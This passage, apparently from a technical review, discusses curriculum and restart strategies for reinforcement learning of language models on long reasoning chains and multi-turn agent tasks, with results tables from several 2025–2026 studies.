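| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Uniform mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems raised accuracy on those problems but barely helped with chains. Training only on the longest chains also failed, as the theory predicts, because 16 attempts at a 3.6% success rate yield only about 0.6 successes per update. With the curriculum, test results suggest that the model could expect about 13 successes per update at the start of the first stage, and 6, 5, 2.5 and 1.5 at the start of the later ones. Even the last stage began with more than twice as many expected successes as direct training.

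The result for the uniform mixture is harder to explain. A lack of successes should leave a model roughly where it started, but the model trained on this mixture fell from 35.1% to 12.7% on two-problem chains. Something else, perhaps an unsuitable setting, probably damaged the run, so its score of zero on five-problem chains is weak evidence against mixing lengths in general.

Most of the gain on five-problem chains came before the model had trained on any. After training on chains of up to four problems, it solved 9.2% of five-problem chains. Training on five-problem chains added only 0.6 points, so the final model still failed on about nine in ten.

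The model trained with the curriculum also solved problems that the starting model could not solve by repeated guessing. With 128 tries on chains of six to eight problems, the model trained on single problems did no better than the starting model, while the curriculum model stayed clearly ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect. Plain RL raised success early on, but its results with 256 tries per problem were less stable. A curriculum that kept training near the limit of the model's ability made more problems solvable within 256 tries.

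### Gains on other tasks

Motwani and colleagues also tested the model on benchmarks it had not trained on. The table gives percentages, and the middle column shows results for RL on unchained GSM8K problems.

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL on single problems | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (harder school arithmetic) | 43.1 | 47.6 | 52.0 |
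| AIME 2024 (olympiad qualifying problems) | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |
| LongBench-v2 (questions about long documents) | 35.0 | 35.3 | 37.9 |

The doubling on AIME 2024 is a rise from about 1.5 correct answers to about 3 on average, out of 30 problems. Scores fell slightly on two tasks, from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry and from 76.2% to 74.9% on a puzzle based on the Game of Life. These tests have no baseline trained on a uniform mixture of chain lengths or on long chains only, so the gains may come from practising on chains in any order. *R-Horizon* (2025) got a related result without a length curriculum. Training on joined problems instead of the original single ones improved performance on joined problems, and the improvement carried over to longer combinations.

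The method also improved other models, by varying amounts. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 11.8% to 35.3% on two-problem chains. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harder mathematics problems went from 26.0% to 31.4% on four-problem chains, while RL on single problems reached 29.0%.

Long problems are often expensive to collect, so Motwani and colleagues tested how many a curriculum needs. In one version, they cut the number of four-problem chains from 100 to 50 and added more single problems. They trained each stage until accuracy stopped rising. The resulting model solved 16.1% of four-problem chains, compared with 16.6% for a model trained on equal numbers of each length, but it needed 24% more training tokens.

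### When the order made no difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from ordering problems by difficulty in a larger set of comparisons, reported in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They also used chained arithmetic with a reward for the final answer, but each step was a single operation instead of a whole word problem. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on problems of one to five steps and tested them on up to 18. They compared uniform sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved after training with GRPO.

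| Model | Untrained, 5 steps | Untrained, 11+ steps | Uniform sampling, 11+ steps | Easy-to-hard, 11+ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 39 | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 75 | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 66 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 98 | 69 | 75 | 76 |

RL helped every model, and the order of training made a difference of at most two points. The order probably mattered little because even the weakest model solved 39% of the longest training problems before training began (first column), about ten times the rate at which the model of Motwani and colleagues solved five-problem chains. Models could therefore learn from problems of every length from the start, without needing a curriculum to help them explore.

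However, the order of training problems does not always matter when the starting success rate is low. In a second set of problems, the model had to combine up to ten quantities in a single inference. The smaller Llama model's success rate on the longest of these rose from 4% to 94% with either uniform sampling or the curriculum. Adding up ten quantities takes much the same skill as adding up six, so practice on the short problems in the mixture probably made the long ones learnable. This agrees with the proof that a network can learn progressively longer tasks from a mixture of lengths, without a curriculum, if neighbouring lengths are close enough.

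Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules and measured only final results, and they note that a curriculum might still speed up learning. *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives some evidence that it can. A second network learned to pick training problems for a 3-billion-parameter model, which needed significantly fewer steps to match or exceed the performance of uniform sampling.

Supervised fine-tuning helps to separate the effects of order from those of exploration, because the model sees the correct answer to every problem and has no reward to find. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compared schedules in this setting. On mathematics problems graded by their number of steps, accuracy was 35.0% with an easy-to-hard curriculum, 35.3% with random order, and 39.0% with a curriculum in which half the examples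 at each stage were drawn at random from all difficulties. The pure curriculum did best on Sudoku, and random order did best on programming.

Ding and Ye explain the differences by how much practice at one difficulty helps at another. If gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on problems of difficulty i, the relative benefit to them of one small update on difficulty j is approximately

(gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

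A value of 1 means that practising on j helps as much as practising on i, and a negative value means it does harm. On Sudoku, practice on the hardest puzzles kept improving the model on easier ones. On the mathematics and programming problems this transfer was weak, so a model that trained only on the hardest level needed more practice on earlier levels. A schedule that used the measure to decide how much old material to repeat beat all three fixed schedules, reaching 42.8% on the mathematics problems.

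The other study found a clear gain from starting with easier problems. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning first. Some first steps lead to a dead end, and the model must search several steps ahead to rule them out. The curriculum increased this search depth by 8 steps each time the model reached 98% accuracy, while the baseline trained on all depths from the start.

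With maximum depths of 96 to 128 steps, both the curriculum and the baseline reached 98% accuracy, but the curriculum needed 1.25 to 2.27 times less computing. At a maximum of 256 steps, the curriculum reached 98% while the baseline levelled off at about 45%. Rare rewards cannot explain this gap, because the model saw the right answer every time. Long problems can evidently be hard to learn from even with perfect feedback, and a curriculum can also help in that case.

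With increments of 64 steps instead of 8, training stalled at a depth of 128. Huang and colleagues also found that progress slowed as depth grew, in a way that suggests each model has a ceiling. The estimated ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 steps for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

### Longer time limits for agents

In other experiments the model acts over many turns, for example by running programs or searching the web, and the curriculum lengthens the episodes. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing and running the code, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They first fine-tuned it on attempts by a stronger model, cut into overlapping pieces that fit into its memory. They then trained it with RL under a time limit of 2 hours, then 4, then 6.

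The reward in KLong is delayed but not sparse. When time runs out, a separate language model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements, so even a two-hour attempt can earn partial credit. Partly filled quantum circuits also earned partial credit in the work of Kwun and colleagues.

On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, fine-tuning on the stronger model's attempts raised the average score from 38.6 to 55.9, and the three RL stages then raised it to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying the stronger model. The effect of lengthening the time limit can't be separated from the effect of additional training, because the ablation includes no run that used six hours throughout. On other benchmarks, the gain from RL was small. For example, the model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs with RL and 304 without it.

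Some studies of shorter tasks also test a long turn limit from the start. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns often led the model into repetitive reasoning and useless actions, and eventually caused training to collapse. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains an agent for web research, a run with a fixed limit of 75 turns did no better at first than a warm-up run with 25 turns, and then got worse. The main run, which gradually raised the limit to 75, avoided the long stretches of poor actions that follow once an agent goes wrong. For credit assignment, a shorter limit means that fewer actions share the blame for a failure.

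In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a range of fixed turn limits on two benchmarks. As the limit rose, success levelled off while computing use kept increasing. Their method adjusts the limit according to the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful attempts. If nine in ten successes take 20 turns or fewer, a limit far above 20 mostly makes failed attempts longer. The method had the best success rates with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

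### Sorting by length and keeping the successes

Rather than improve the reward signal, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, largely replaced RL with supervised training. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on household tasks, simple science experiments and online shopping, all in text. Training had three stages:

1. The model learns from worked examples of successful attempts, with reasoning written by stronger models.
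2. A stronger model invents new tasks, and the model trains on them in order of length, shortest first.
3. The model attempts tasks itself, and trains further on the attempts that succeeded.

Average success across the benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 80.6% after the first stage, 85.2% after the second and 88.2% after the third. The second stage introduced both new tasks and an ordering, and no run used the same tasks unsorted, so the 4.6-point gain may come from the extra data rather than the ordering. On the science tasks, the final model's lead over the next-best method was larger on medium and long tasks (14 and 12 points) than on tasks of up to ten steps.

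On the same science tasks, adding GRPO after the first stage lowered success from 76.3% to 69.9% on familiar types of task and from 77.7% to 64.4% on new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward is too weak a signal for RL here, and that using it only to select attempts avoids the credit-assignment problem. The second claim is too strong, because training on successful attempts still reinforces every action in them, useful or not, as REINFORCE does. Selecting attempts more likely helps by keeping training stable, since the model keeps training on the earlier examples and never updates on a failed attempt.

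### Starting from a teacher's attempt

A language-model agent can also start partway through a task if a program first replays the opening actions of a successful attempt. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and attempts by a stronger teacher. They cut each attempt at up to three points where the model's uncertainty about the next token changed sharply, and trained the model to continue from those points as well as from the usual start. Their full method also trains the model on the teacher's actions before the cut.

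The tests were TextCraft (crafting items from recipes), BabyAI, and the household tasks of ALFWorld. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over eight attempts per task.

| Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 58.8 | 23.6 |
| Imitating the teacher | 83.9 | 84.4 | 38.6 |
| GRPO from the usual start | 64.9 | 93.5 | 63.6 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 86.6 | 94.9 | 74.3 |
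| Restarts from the teacher's attempts | 66.3 | 92.9 | 52.6 |
| Restarts, plus training on the teacher's actions | 81.6 | 94.3 | 70.3 |

Restarts alone were no better than plain GRPO on BabyAI and clearly worse on ALFWorld. The restart points were fixed, whereas Salimans and Chen had found it essential in Montezuma's Revenge to move them gradually towards the beginning. The full method did much better than restarts alone, but imitation followed by plain GRPO had a higher average on all three benchmarks. The full method solved the largest share of tasks at least once in eight attempts, although on BabyAI it led imitation followed by GRPO by only two tasks out of 90. Most results come from single runs.

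Exploration was hardly an obstacle in BabyAI because the pretrained model succeeded in 59% of attempts before any further training. Plain RL therefore had enough successes to learn from.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, tested how the starting point should move. Their models had to complete requests over several turns by calling software functions, and were rewarded only for finishing correctly. The threshold rule moved the start earlier when at least 12 of 16 attempts succeeded and later when at most one did. Two other rules chose the start from all the points between function calls. One chose at random, and the other favoured points where past results suggested a mixture of successes and failures. The table gives success rates in per cent on whole tasks, without help.

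| Starting points in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the beginning (plain GRPO) | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Threshold rule, beginning first | 22.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Threshold rule, near the end first | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Random points | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Points chosen from past results | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Starting near the end was better than starting at the beginning for all three models, but with the threshold rule the two smaller models gained little over plain GRPO. Random starting points did better than the threshold rule for two of the three models, and choosing starting points from past results added another 1.0 to 4.7 points. For the smallest model, most of the gain came from practising from many different positions rather than from choosing them well.

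Choosing starting points from past results works by reducing the share of groups in which every attempt fails. For the 8B model, that share fell from 43% to 23% over training with plain GRPO, and from 33% to 12% with chosen starting points. Training with the threshold rule also took about 8% less GPU time than plain GRPO, because the model writes less when the opening is replayed.

The gains did not always carry over to new kinds of request. On types of request absent from training, such as those that lack a necessary detail, the 4B model scored 34.7% when trained with the threshold rule, 40.3% with plain GRPO, and 42.7% with points chosen from past results. Kim and colleagues trained each model once per method, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

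Moving the start back in equal steps may be a poor choice because the difficulty of a problem is often concentrated at one point. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tested this by giving a model the beginnings of correct solutions to five hard problems, cut off at different lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero until the given text included one key step, and then jumped. A model that starts before that step gets almost no reward, and may have little left to learn if it starts after it, so with equal steps most of the training can go to starting points from which the model learns little.
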